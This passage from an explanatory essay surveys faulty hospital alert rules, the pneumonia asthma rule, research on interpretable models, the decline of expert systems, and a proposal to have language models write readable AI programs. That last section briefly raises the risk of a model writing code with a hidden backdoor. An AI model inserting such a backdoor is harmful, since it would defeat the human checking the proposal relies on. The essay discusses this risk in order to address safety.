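In the other two cases, the rules' text was unchanged and there were too many alerts rather than too few. One case followed a software upgrade that included a cleanup of the code that processed reminders. A healthy two-month-old boy's record filled up with suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. Across the system, alerts fired about 1.24 million times instead of the expected 381,000. The other case involved an alert that recommends drugs that stop blood platelets clumping together, such as aspirin, to patients with coronary artery disease. The rule relied on a separate drug classification service to identify patients already taking one. After somebody restarted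 the service's server, it began to report that no drug belonged to that class, so the alert fired for patients already on aspirin.

Users complained about both faults almost immediately. The upgrade fault lasted a few days and the aspirin fault 19 days, compared with more than two years for the lead alert fault and more than three for the amiodarone fault.

### How often it happens elsewhere

To find out whether other hospitals had the same trouble, the team surveyed a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

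The sample is small and, as the researchers say, not representative. People with a malfunction to report may have been more likely to answer. But respondents could report only the faults they knew about. Of the 29, 24 had learned of malfunctions from users, who are much less likely to notice a missing alert than a wrong one.

A larger study followed. Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), collected 68 cases from 14 American health care organisations and classified them by cause:

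| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in building the rule | 14 | A rule for an inhaled steroid also fired for the nasal spray |
| Mistake in designing the rule | 11 | The expert left out some forms of heparin, a blood thinner |
| New code or term | 10 | A new form of an epilepsy drug was not on the rule's list |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import routine scrambled diagnosis codes |
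| Move from one computer system to another | 7 | An unfinished rule went live by accident |
| New kind of value | 6 | Stored weights changed from pounds to kilograms |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 | A drug classification service answered "false" every time |
| Mismatch between an alert's wording and its logic | 3 | An alert cited a diagnosis that was not on the patient's problem list |
| Rule on or off by mistake | 2 | A flu vaccine alert stayed off while a staff member was on leave |
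| Change to a shared component | 1 | An edit meant for one rule broke another |

The first two kinds of mistake in the table, and the mismatched wording, were faults in the rules themselves. They account for 28 of the 68 cases, and a careful reader with the right knowledge could have found many of them. In one, an analyst had typed 10 instead of 16 as the minimum age for chlamydia screening. Another 30 came from new codes, new values, defects in the record software and failures of outside services, and in those the rule could still be exactly what its author had intended. The last cause in the table, which accounts for only one case, is the kind of side effect that XCON's maintainers had to watch for.

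Users reported 37 of the 68 faults. Staff or researchers found 17 by looking at how often alerts fired, five from the reasons doctors typed when they dismissed an alert, and five by testing. The count for testing understates its value because the study left out most faults that hospitals had caught before a rule went live. Thirty-one of the rules had worked correctly at first, so testing them only on the day of release would not have been enough.

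*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, all caused by the way records code how a drug enters the body.

### Watching how often each alert fires

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, applied the graph method at a university hospital in Oregon that used software from Epic, a major vendor. One of them inspected five years of history for 226 alerts and picked out 21 that looked odd. They found that eight had changed for good reasons and four had malfunctioned, but they could not explain the other nine. Neither the users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions.

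One of the four alerts applied to a clinic for patients with blood cancers, where doctors need a patient's height to calculate many drug doses. It asked for a height if the record had none. It stopped firing after March 2014 because the hospital had discontinued the "department" named in the rule. In this software a department is mostly a unit for billing and scheduling, so a hospital can discontinue one while the doctors and patients carry on as before.

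Four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months (an alert-month is one alert active for one month) is a rate of slightly more than one a year for a hospital with 200 alerts. If all nine unexplained cases were also malfunctions, the rate would be nearly four a year.

The researchers also tested whether a computer could do the inspecting. They used control charts, a method from factory quality control that flags a count unusually far from the average or a long run of counts on one side of it. The method needs a stable history, which 154 of the alerts had. It flagged 18 of the 19 alerts in that group that had looked odd to the expert (95%), but also 44 that had looked normal, so only 29% of its warnings matched the expert's judgment. These figures measure agreement with a person looking at graphs. Nobody investigated the alerts that had looked normal, so the share of all malfunctions the charts would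 catch is unknown.

Live monitoring has had at least one clear success. A hospital in the 2018 collection sent its scan orders to an outside service that judged whether each scan was appropriate. A connection failed and no advice came back for four days. Nobody complained, but an automatic monitor detected the problem when the alert went from more than 1,000 firings a day to none. A slow decline like that of the amiodarone alert would be harder to catch, and monitoring the inputs may work better in such cases. A sudden drop in prescriptions for an older brand on the rule's list led an analyst to the missing epilepsy drug shown in the table.

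A change in how often an alert fires does not always mean that the software is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening of about 1,500 alerts that interrupt a doctor or nurse at the Mayo Clinic. One alert, about precautions for infectious patients, began firing much more often in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to the live system. But the clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear a mask, and the alert was also interrupting bedside nurses who did not consider it their job. The study gives no overall rate of malfunction, and because it concentrated on the alerts that staff dismissed most often, it was unlikely to find one that had stopped firing.

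### Testing after every change

Wright and colleagues recommend testing rules in the live system after any related change and after every major upgrade, including rules that nobody meant to change. This would very likely have caught the failure of the lead alert. Whether it would have caught the amiodarone failure depends on the test patient. A patient created before November 2009 would have had the old number, so the alert would have fired normally. To find the fault, the tester would have needed to enter a new prescription and date it at least a year back.

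Kassakian and colleagues agree that analysts should test a rule whenever they edit it, but they think retesting every rule after every change elsewhere in the record is unrealistic because such changes are too frequent. Their hospital's system for warning analysts about changes that might affect their work relied on people to keep it up to date.

### Quick to repair, sometimes

The hospital fixed the amiodarone alert the day after Wright noticed it was missing. Staff could read the rule, see that its code for the drug was out of date, and add the new one, so that the alert worked for patients with either code. This is a real advantage of explicit rules, because a change of code could also cause errors in a model trained on old records, and that model might have no single line to correct.

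The other cases were harder to explain. The aspirin fault took weeks to locate, even though users had reported it immediately, because the cause was in a different system. In Oregon, the record software overwrote the old version of a rule whenever somebody edited it, which is one reason nine anomalies went unexplained. In October 2010, somebody lengthened the list of drugs that should suppress an alert about coronary artery disease. This should have reduced the number of alerts, but the number at least doubled, then later fell to just below its old level. The pharmacy staff involved could not explain either change.

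Correcting the software may also leave bad data behind. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) was moving its hospitals to a new record system from Oracle. When a patient from a converted hospital visited one still using the old system, the old software checked new prescriptions against drug codes in a shared database. According to MDedge, staff at one of the older sites found an incorrect medication order on 31 March 2023, which led to the discovery that the new system had been sending wrong codes. Checks for allergies and dangerous drug combinations had been using those codes. At a congressional hearing, a speaker citing the department's Inspector General said that this might affect at least 250,000 veterans.

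Nextgov's *Issues with VA's new EHR have contributed to patient harms* (2024) reports that the coding error was fixed within a week of its discovery, but the fix did not correct the codes already sent. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* lists its recommendation to correct those codes as closed on 6 February 2025, 22 months after staff found the wrong order.

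## The pneumonia rule: when reading a model exposed a danger

Hospitals found most of their faulty alert rules through complaints or counts of how often an alert fired. In a mid-1990s pneumonia project, however, researchers found a dangerous rule by reading it. The usual test of such a model, on patients whose records were not used to build it, would have supported the rule. This is probably the strongest single case for making a model's structure readable.

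### How asthma came to look protective

The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The researchers trained several kinds of model on the same records. The most accurate was a neural network, a type of model that people cannot read.

Another was a set of if-then rules that a program had learned from examples, as in the soybean study. Buchanan and Cooper, who had both worked on MYCIN, were among the researchers behind it. One of the rules the program learned was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

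Rich Caruana, who had worked on the neural network, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that nobody needed a medical background to question the finding that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients. The team asked the project's doctors, who considered the pattern and said it was probably real. They saw asthma as a serious risk for someone with pneumonia, so hospitals probably admitted these patients immediately, sometimes to intensive care. People with asthma also pay more attention to their breathing and get help sooner. Because of this faster care, fewer of them died.

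Some invented figures show the problem. Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 20% would die if they stayed at home, but doctors put them in intensive care, where only 5% die. The records contain the 5% death rate, so a program trained on them correctly predicts that patients with asthma die less often. If a hospital uses this prediction to send them home, 20% will die.

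Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger. Those with asthma had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them low-risk would have scored better than one that rated them high-risk.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the team gave up its most accurate model, a neural network. On one set of records, the network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each fact about the patient a fixed weight. The score is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so guessing would get 0.5. On a second set, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

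The researchers were sure that the network had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that, for example by leaving patients with asthma out of the training records. But they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns they did not know about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, the network might have recommended sending them home as well. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct this by changing one weight from negative to zero or above.

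The doctors' explanation was a judgement, and Caruana does not describe anyone checking it against a list of who had gone into intensive care. No hospital used the network, so nobody knows how much harm it would have done. But even if the explanation was only partly right, using the rule to decide who could go home would have been dangerous.

### The same records, twenty years later

In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second set of records, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a generalised additive model, which has the form

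risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + ...

The program learns each f from the records as a curve, which a person can view as a graph. The model also includes ten terms that each combine two facts, such as age and cancer. Each point on the risk score multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise a patient's risk of death from 10% to at least 23%.

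This model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two hard-to-read methods that combine many decision trees. The differences are small, but the readable model was at least as accurate as the alternatives.

The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause. Nobody had noticed the latter two patterns in the 1990s. According to Caruana, the rule learner had not produced any rules about chest pain, so reading its rules could not have revealed that danger. He does not mention what weight logistic regression gave to chest pain, which someone could have looked up at the time.

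The graphs also revealed an oddity in the records. No patient's recorded heart rate was between 40 and 120, and for 91% it was zero. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered zero for anyone whose heart rate was normal or unmeasured.

Someone who finds a dangerous term still has to decide how to correct it. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma graph or having an expert redraw it to show a higher risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing such models, gives patients with asthma an average risk and calls this a conservative edit, since their real risk may be higher. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) also describes adding the missing information to the data and retraining the model, which would then probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. But if hospitals almost never sent these patients home, the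 records can't show how many would have died at home, so doctors have to use their own knowledge to decide how large the correction should be.

The original rule would be right for another purpose. An insurer predicting how many patients will survive under normal care should count asthma as lowering the risk. Someone checking the rule therefore has to know how the hospital intends to use the prediction, and the rule doesn't include that information.

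### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, turned this kind of example into a general argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to the common practice of training a model that nobody can read and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. If the second model always matched the first, she points out, nobody would need the first. If it matches 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

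An explanation can also match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model reached them. Suppose a model predicts whether a released prisoner will be rearrested from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race in the data. A second model, built to explain the first, might imitate it well with the rule that black prisoners are likely to be rearrested, even though the first model does not use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to assess prisoners. MYCIN did not have this weakness, because its explanations printed the rules it had executed.

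Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She finds that simple and complex methods often do about equally well when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or number of past crimes. Her main example is a list of three rules about age and past crimes that a program learned from data. The list predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. If a clerk mistypes 1% of those facts at random, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

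When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods they tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped the team find problems in the data, and correcting those problems led to significant improvements.

The 1990s pneumonia project is a partial counterexample, because the best readable model on one set of records was far less accurate than the network. Better methods later produced a readable model that, according to Caruana, was as accurate as the old networks. In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues go further than Rudin and call the trade-off between accuracy and readability "an artefact of model design". They report language models that meet their constraints and perform as well as equivalent ordinary ones, but acknowledge that no human can meaningfully process a rule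 with a thousand conditions.

A model can become hard to read well before that point. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, began with a formula for predicting loan defaults that multiplied 42 quantities together. Nothing in it was hidden, but it was too long to be very useful as an explanation. How much accuracy the model lost when simplified depended heavily on how simple the reader needed it to be. Cutting it to about seven quantities lowered its accuracy score only from 0.886 to 0.885, on a scale where guessing would get about 0.10. Turning those quantities into a checklist of yes-or-no conditions lowered the score to 0.300, though the researchers deliberately used simple cut-off points, so a better checklist is surely possible.

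Rudin's argument about explanations is logically sound. Her claim that people can detect bias and other faults more easily in a readable model is about how readers behave, so researchers can test it.

### Whether readers notice a model's mistakes

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 professionals a model that predicted how many bicycles people would rent at a given hour. It was the kind of model Caruana used, with a graph for each input. The researchers had deliberately trained it on too little data, so it contained implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind.

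The researchers helped the participants by telling them that the model was imperfect and giving them 16 practice cases with the right answers, including eight that the model got badly wrong. The participants then predicted rentals for new cases with an average error of 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model. But when asked which of six ranges on a graph contained a serious error, they chose correctly only about 33% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. If they either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it for about one question in five.

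Half of the participants could ask a chatbot about the model, and the others had written guidance. The chatbot made no significant difference. The study had no group without the graphs, so common sense about the weather or the practice cases, rather than the graphs, may have helped participants beat the model. The study was also a small pilot and did not require expertise in bicycle rental.

The main experiments in this line of research are older and much larger. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000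 for each square foot, and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what a model would predict before they saw its prediction. Those who saw the two-fact model's weights guessed best, which is good evidence that a short readable model can also be transparent. However, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model, although following them more closely would have made them more accurate.

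The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was far too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and did not account for the odd layout. Participants who could see the weights corrected this price less than those who could not. The second experiment used prices typical of the whole United States and had the same result.

In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing any model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the display of weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some participants a prominent warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the weights did worse again when they got no warning, but about as well as the others when they got one.

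These results count against the assumption that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. They do not show that readable models generally make people worse at finding errors, because the participants were not property experts, the harmful effect appeared only on unusual apartments, and a simple warning largely removed it.

Later studies have mostly found that showing people a model's workings makes little difference. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports that the number of facts in an explanation had no detectable effect on how well participants could tell which of two models was more accurate. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), about half of the 280 participants saw the graphs of a bicycle model. Seeing the graphs did not significantly change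 how many people chose to rely on the model, but being allowed to adjust its predictions did.

*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined the results of many experiments. People did better with an AI system that explained its predictions than without one, but the explanations were not the main reason for the improvement. Many of these experiments measured people's decisions rather than whether they could find a fault in the model, so they are only indirect evidence about a case like the asthma rule.

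### Following rules and doubting them

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues studied if-then rules. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed a practice test. Each participant worked with short sets of rules that recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens. For example, if an alien had certain symptoms, it needed a certain class of drug.

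People took roughly ten seconds longer to reach a correct answer when a rule set had ten lines instead of two. They took about twenty seconds longer when the rules introduced new concepts, defining each one and then referring to it by name. They were faster when the rules spelled out the concept each time. This complicates improving rules like MYCIN's by adding the intermediate concepts that Clancey found missing, although a doctor would already know most of them.

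The type of question affected accuracy, but neither length nor new concepts clearly did, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. Participants made the most mistakes when they had to work out whether changing one fact about the alien would change the outcome. A maintainer faces a similar question when predicting how a program will treat a slightly different case, and XCON's maintainers had thousands of rules to consider.

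Lage and colleagues used aliens in their task so that participants would have no relevant knowledge. The participants could therefore follow a rule but had no grounds for doubting it. The asthma rule was easy to doubt because everyone on the pneumonia project knew that asthma affects the lungs.

Without that kind of knowledge, readers may be unable to explain what a graph shows. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump. The second might reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently or chance patterns in the data, but the researchers could not tell which.

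A study can also find that readers understand a questionable rule but not test whether they would challenge it. Lumadjeng and colleagues showed 36 people several simplified versions of their loan model, and between 92% and 100% of answers about the effect of a given condition were correct. One of the conditions for predicting default was a high income. That may be a real pattern once the model has taken the other facts into account, but a loan officer would want to know why it was there. The study asked which version people found easiest and which they would use, but did not test whether they would challenge any of the conditions.

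The asthma rule was also short, and doctors were available to explain it. They recognised that the pattern was probably real, and therefore dangerous, where an outsider might have dismissed it as a fluke in the data. A large model is much harder to discuss in this way. For a second project, predicting which patients would soon return to hospital, Caruana and colleagues built a model of the same type with more than 4,000 terms. Their paper showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

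Finally, the pneumonia team had a reason to look, because it was planning to try a model on real patients. The lead-test alert that checked whether a two-year-old smoked was at least as absurd as the asthma rule, but nobody had a reason to read it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also benefited from having a reason to look, since they needed apartments that their model would misprice. They could see from its weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Many of their participants saw the same weights, but their task was to estimate a price.

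## Did brittleness end the expert system boom?

Companies were investing roughly $1 billion a year in expert systems by 1985, according to estimates that Senator (2026) cites in *Implications for AI Research*. Within a few years that investment had collapsed, and none of the four best-known specialist vendors exists today. The collapse would prove that symbolic AI programs were unreliable, as critics often assume, only if customers gave up their expert systems because the advice was bad. Companies drop useful software for many other reasons.

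### What became of the early systems

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used the telephone to track down a subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, while most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned.

Gill found that many systems were short-lived for reasons that seemed to be mainly managerial, rather than because they failed to meet technical or economic objectives. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep the developers, the project ran into trouble when it moved from development to maintenance, or the organisation's priorities changed.

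This is the best evidence against the simple story, but some of these causes are less purely managerial than they look. Losing a developer matters much less if a newcomer can read the rules and safely change them. But new maintainers at DEC needed months of training, and Clancey needed the original authors to explain MYCIN's rules to him. Some of what Gill counts as managerial may therefore reflect how hard it is to take over existing rules. That difficulty weakens the case for readable rules, even if the systems gave good advice.

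A telephone survey is also a poor way to detect brittleness, because a program can meet its objectives on ordinary cases and fail on unusual ones without its owner knowing, as happened with the hospital alerts. And a survival rate of one third is hard to judge without the rate for ordinary business software of the same age.

*Expert Systems Usage* (Gill, 1996), a follow-up on systems from the same period, found that long-term use was related to how a system had changed its users' work, so accuracy alone would not have been enough to keep a program in use. The finding fitted theories of job design, which predict that people will like a system more if it gives them more control over a task or makes the task less routine.

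Case histories show how the causes combine. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, describe eight systems that they helped to develop at Nokia's research centre in Finland from 1986 onwards. They chose the most influential and widely used systems, so the eight are not typical.

| System | Task | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing industrial plants | Moved to a separate company in 1989; still in use in 2002 |
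| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Only the circuit-drawing interface lasted |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Users preferred to schedule by hand; moved to a separate company in 1992 |
| CabCon | Designing cables | Trial use until 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Configured several hundred deliveries; ended about 1997 |
| DMG | Diagnosing faults in radio links | Production use until about 1992 |
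| DXLib | Finding technical documents | Still in use in 2002 |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans | Production use at a Finnish bank |

CabCon comes closest to having failed because of brittleness. Customers wanted more kinds of cable than its rules covered, and because it had no graphical interface, engineers found it awkward to correct its proposals. DXCON was slow, with some operations taking half an hour, but it did its job until Nokia's fixed-line exchange business shrank. RFT was meant to pass on the design rules of experienced engineers. A prototype was fairly easy to build, but keeping the rules up to date became a problem.

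Nurminen and colleagues also point out that a narrow system is especially vulnerable to change. If a new technology alters the problem slightly, the system may no longer cover it. This makes brittleness hard to distinguish from poor upkeep, because if a company stops paying for new rules, more and more cases will fall outside the old ones.

### The builders' explanations

The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is the transcript of a meeting where people who had built and sold expert systems argued about why the business declined. The moderator, Burt Grad, repeatedly compared expert systems with relational databases, the standard way of storing business records in linked tables. He said many database companies had disappeared too, but their industry had become enormous, and he asked why the expert system industry had not.

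Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped lead DENDRAL, recalled asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what message to take back to America, and being told, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Lenat blamed the tools. Customers who bought ART, a powerful package from Inference, generally began by switching off its advanced features because they did not understand them, and what remained was too limited to be worth the cost. Others thought the companies had been badly run. IntelliCorp, which Feigenbaum co-founded, went through five chief executives.

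Brad Allen, of Inference, thought early success had misled everyone. His company was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it began shipping, but much of the early demand came from government money and research groups trying something new. When vendors approached the departments that ran a company's main computers, they met what Feigenbaum called a giant wall. A manager at Shell thought it was crazy to suggest putting Lisp, the language of most AI research, on the company's machine.

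Paul Harmon, who had edited a newsletter on the industry, argued that there had never been much of a market. Thirty years later, he said, companies were still not asking for expert systems. Lenat and Peter Friedland, of IntelliCorp, flatly disagreed.

Nobody at the meeting argued that customers had left because the programs gave wrong advice. The attendees had sold the programs, so their silence on this point is weak evidence, although they were frank about their own choice of managers. Software Memories' *AI memories* gives a less friendly account. Its author, who earned a large bonus for helping one of the most heavily promoted vendors raise money, recalls that the company did little to overcome the technology's technical problems.

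### Promises, hardware and absorption

Historians of the period put more weight on inflated promises. Technology's Stories (2018) describes AI's history as a series of booms and busts, and examines the role that promises about future AI played in them. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* attributes the downturn of the late 1980s to a government-funded bubble of hype. Gill reports that forecasters had predicted a $4 billion market, but the actual market was smaller by an order of magnitude. It was still worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which would have been a respectable result without the forecast.

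Senator gives brittleness a larger role. He lists it first among the limitations that led people to regard expert systems as a failed technology, and describes their results at the edge of their knowledge as "unreliable at best". He also names their lack of common sense, their inability to learn and the cost of maintaining them. These weaknesses are real, but he does not report how many customers left because of them. He adds a commercial limit unrelated to reliability. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so even a program that solved it would not save much work.

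Hardware was also a burden. Many early systems ran on expensive workstations built for Lisp, and cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them. This explains what happened to the workstation makers better than it explains the fate of expert systems. In a survey of British business, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found support for an analyst's view that American workstations had made very little impact there, because British software for personal computers dominated the market. But another British survey, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that expert systems were used very little, and often in routine roles. Harmon also recalled that the sellers of personal-computer tools faded at about the same time as everyone else.

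Some of the technology outlived its vendors by becoming part of ordinary software. Feigenbaum told the museum's meeting that staff from the database company Oracle had attended a tutorial he gave in the mid-1980s. By the afternoon coffee break, they had decided that they could build the technique into their own product and did not need the specialists. Rule processing later became a feature of Oracle's database and others. Several of the old vendors resold their inference engines as tools for "business rules", which apply a company's policies automatically. Harmon had heard that the bank Wells Fargo had 300 people working on such rules.

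The label "expert system" faded faster in research than in practice. Senator counted titles at the main American AI conference and at a companion conference that, until 1997, accepted only programs already in use. Expert systems disappeared from the main conference's titles in the early 1990s, but the word "expert" still appeared in seven of 22 titles at the companion conference in 1990 and four of 18 in 1996.

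He mainly aims to compare that boom with the one in language models. The main conference had nine papers with "expert" in the title in 1982, and 264 with "large language model" or its abbreviation in 2025. Both booms relied on specialised hardware, though some of the world's richest companies now supply it. The knowledge in a language model comes from text on the internet, so it is far broader than any set of hand-written rules, but nobody has checked it and people can hardly examine it.

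Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, in a slow return to realism, or in explosion, where the technology meets expectations and transforms the world. He thinks the expert system boom ended in disillusionment. He hopes the language model boom will end in realism but does not rule out explosion. His example of explosion is the internet, which reached that point despite what he calls growing pains after the hype of the late 1990s. So by his account, inflated expectations can surround a technology that works. He deliberately does not address whether language models can reason or will stop making things up, so his comparison is a better guide to funding than to reliability.

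### Knowledge that experts cannot state

A more general explanation is that expert systems had to fail, whoever ran the companies, because skilled people cannot put their skill into rules. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, argued in the 1980s that beginners follow rules, while experts respond to the whole situation without applying rules. If they were right, a knowledge engineer who presses an expert for rules will get something like a beginner's version of the skill.

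Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, turns the history of expert systems into a proof about language models:

1. Suppose that people could fully explain a language model.
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that described its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
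5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the first step.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that readable rules can't fully capture. On this view, expert systems already had the other abilities forty years ago.

The argument fails at the fourth step. History shows that the rules people managed to write were weaker than a language model, but the proof works only if every possible set of rules is weaker. Suppose a model always gives its most likely answer. Someone could in principle write one rule for each input, stating the model's reply to it. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words and inputs of exactly ten words, this would take about 10⁴⁷ rules. A person could read any one of them, and together they would match the model on those inputs.

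Nobody could write or study such a list. If "human-readable" means that a person could understand the whole set, Cheng's conclusion may well be true. But the failure of some companies and programs in the 1980s cannot prove it, because their builders tried only a tiny fraction of the possible rules.

Cheng argues that separate if-then rules, however many there are, cannot in principle capture quantities that vary continuously and together. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. His best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the wear on the blade and at least four other things, and the best value of each depends on the others.

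They can approximate them, however. Dividing seven quantities into ten bands each gives ten million combinations, and narrower bands would give a closer match. At the two rules a week that Michie estimated for AL/X, writing ten million rules would take about 96,000 years. An expert system for butchery would therefore be impractical, but only because of the number of rules it would need. Computers also store a language model's parameters with limited precision. Formulas can often replace huge numbers of separate cases. Nokia's NICAD used readable formulas to link the dimensions of boiler plants with thousands of components, so that a change to one part carried through to the others.

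Rules also captured some subjects well. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published accounts of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours or less. People seldom publish their failures, so this count does not give a success rate. MATIAS needed a few thousand rules and was hard to check and maintain, but it worked. Most of its knowledge was already in the bank's documents on loan policies and regulations. Harmon likewise said that business rules were easy to capture because somebody had already written the procedures down.

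One example from the museum's meeting did involve expert judgement. GMAC, which financed the cars in General Motors dealers' showrooms, had only two people who could tell from a dealer's accounts that fraud or mismanagement might lead to bankruptcy. Denny Brown's team at Teknowledge built a program to do this. Shortly before the program was ready to test, a dealer's bankruptcy cost GMAC $8 million. When GMAC later ran the program on that dealer's past accounts, the program detected the problem in accounts from about a year before the collapse. Brown gave no figure for false alarms. He said that such projects required graduates with master's degrees in AI from Stanford.

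Rules may be able to express knowledge that experts cannot state. In the soybean study, learned rules did much better than the pathologist's own. PEIRS grew to about 2,400 useful rules from the after-the-fact justifications that Compton and Jansen described. Polanyi's remark is about what people can tell, so Cheng's stronger claim does not follow from it.

Ordinary language supports Cheng's argument better. After decades of work, Cyc still understood English less well than the chatbots of 2023. This is good evidence that people cannot write enough rules by hand, but it doesn't show whether a program could write enough of them.

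## Having language models write the readable rules

Language models can now write in minutes a set of rules that would have taken a knowledge engineer weeks. In July 2023 Joar Skalse, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford, proposed using this ability to make AI safer. His post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, suggests having an uninterpretable language model write an AI program that people can read, check and then use in place of the model.

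### Proofs, chess moves and homeopathy

Skalse begins by contrasting a mathematical proof with a chess move. A competent reader can check a proof, so it does not matter who wrote it. To trust a chess move, a person has to be good at chess or trust the player. Much of what people want from AI is like the chess move, because they cannot or do not want to check every answer. They have to trust the network that gave the answer, or the training that produced the network, and both are hard to assess. If the network instead writes a readable chess program, people who have checked the program can trust its moves without trusting the network.

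His practical example is medical advice. Developers can train a chatbot not to recommend homeopathy, but they cannot try every question or work out what all its numbers do. If a language model wrote an expert system instead, people might be able to establish that no input would make that system recommend homeopathy.

This example suits rules well because somebody can read a fixed list of the only treatments the program can recommend. But Skalse also wants the advice to be truthful, and nobody can tell from the list whether each patient gets the right treatment. People can check a proof because mathematics has exact standards for what counts as one, but MYCIN's builders had no such standard for good treatment.

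Skalse conceded that people would still need to get the model to write the code without a backdoor, a hidden feature that causes harm in circumstances its author has chosen. He thought this would be much easier than making a powerful AI safe to act freely in the world, since a model can write software without lasting goals of its own.

### The replies

A commenter called Beren objected that only a generally intelligent AI could write a readable program with general intelligence, and that writing one might be much harder than training a network. He pointed out that every known example of intelligence is a brain or a trained network, not an expert system. Skalse agreed that the task might need a very capable AI, but he wanted to get trustworthy programs out of such an AI, not to avoid building it. He added that if no readable program can do a task, nobody will ever fully explain a network that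 does it, because a full explanation would itself be such a program. Cheng's proof relies on much the same connection. Skalse acknowledged, however, that a readable program may exist even if no person or model can find it.

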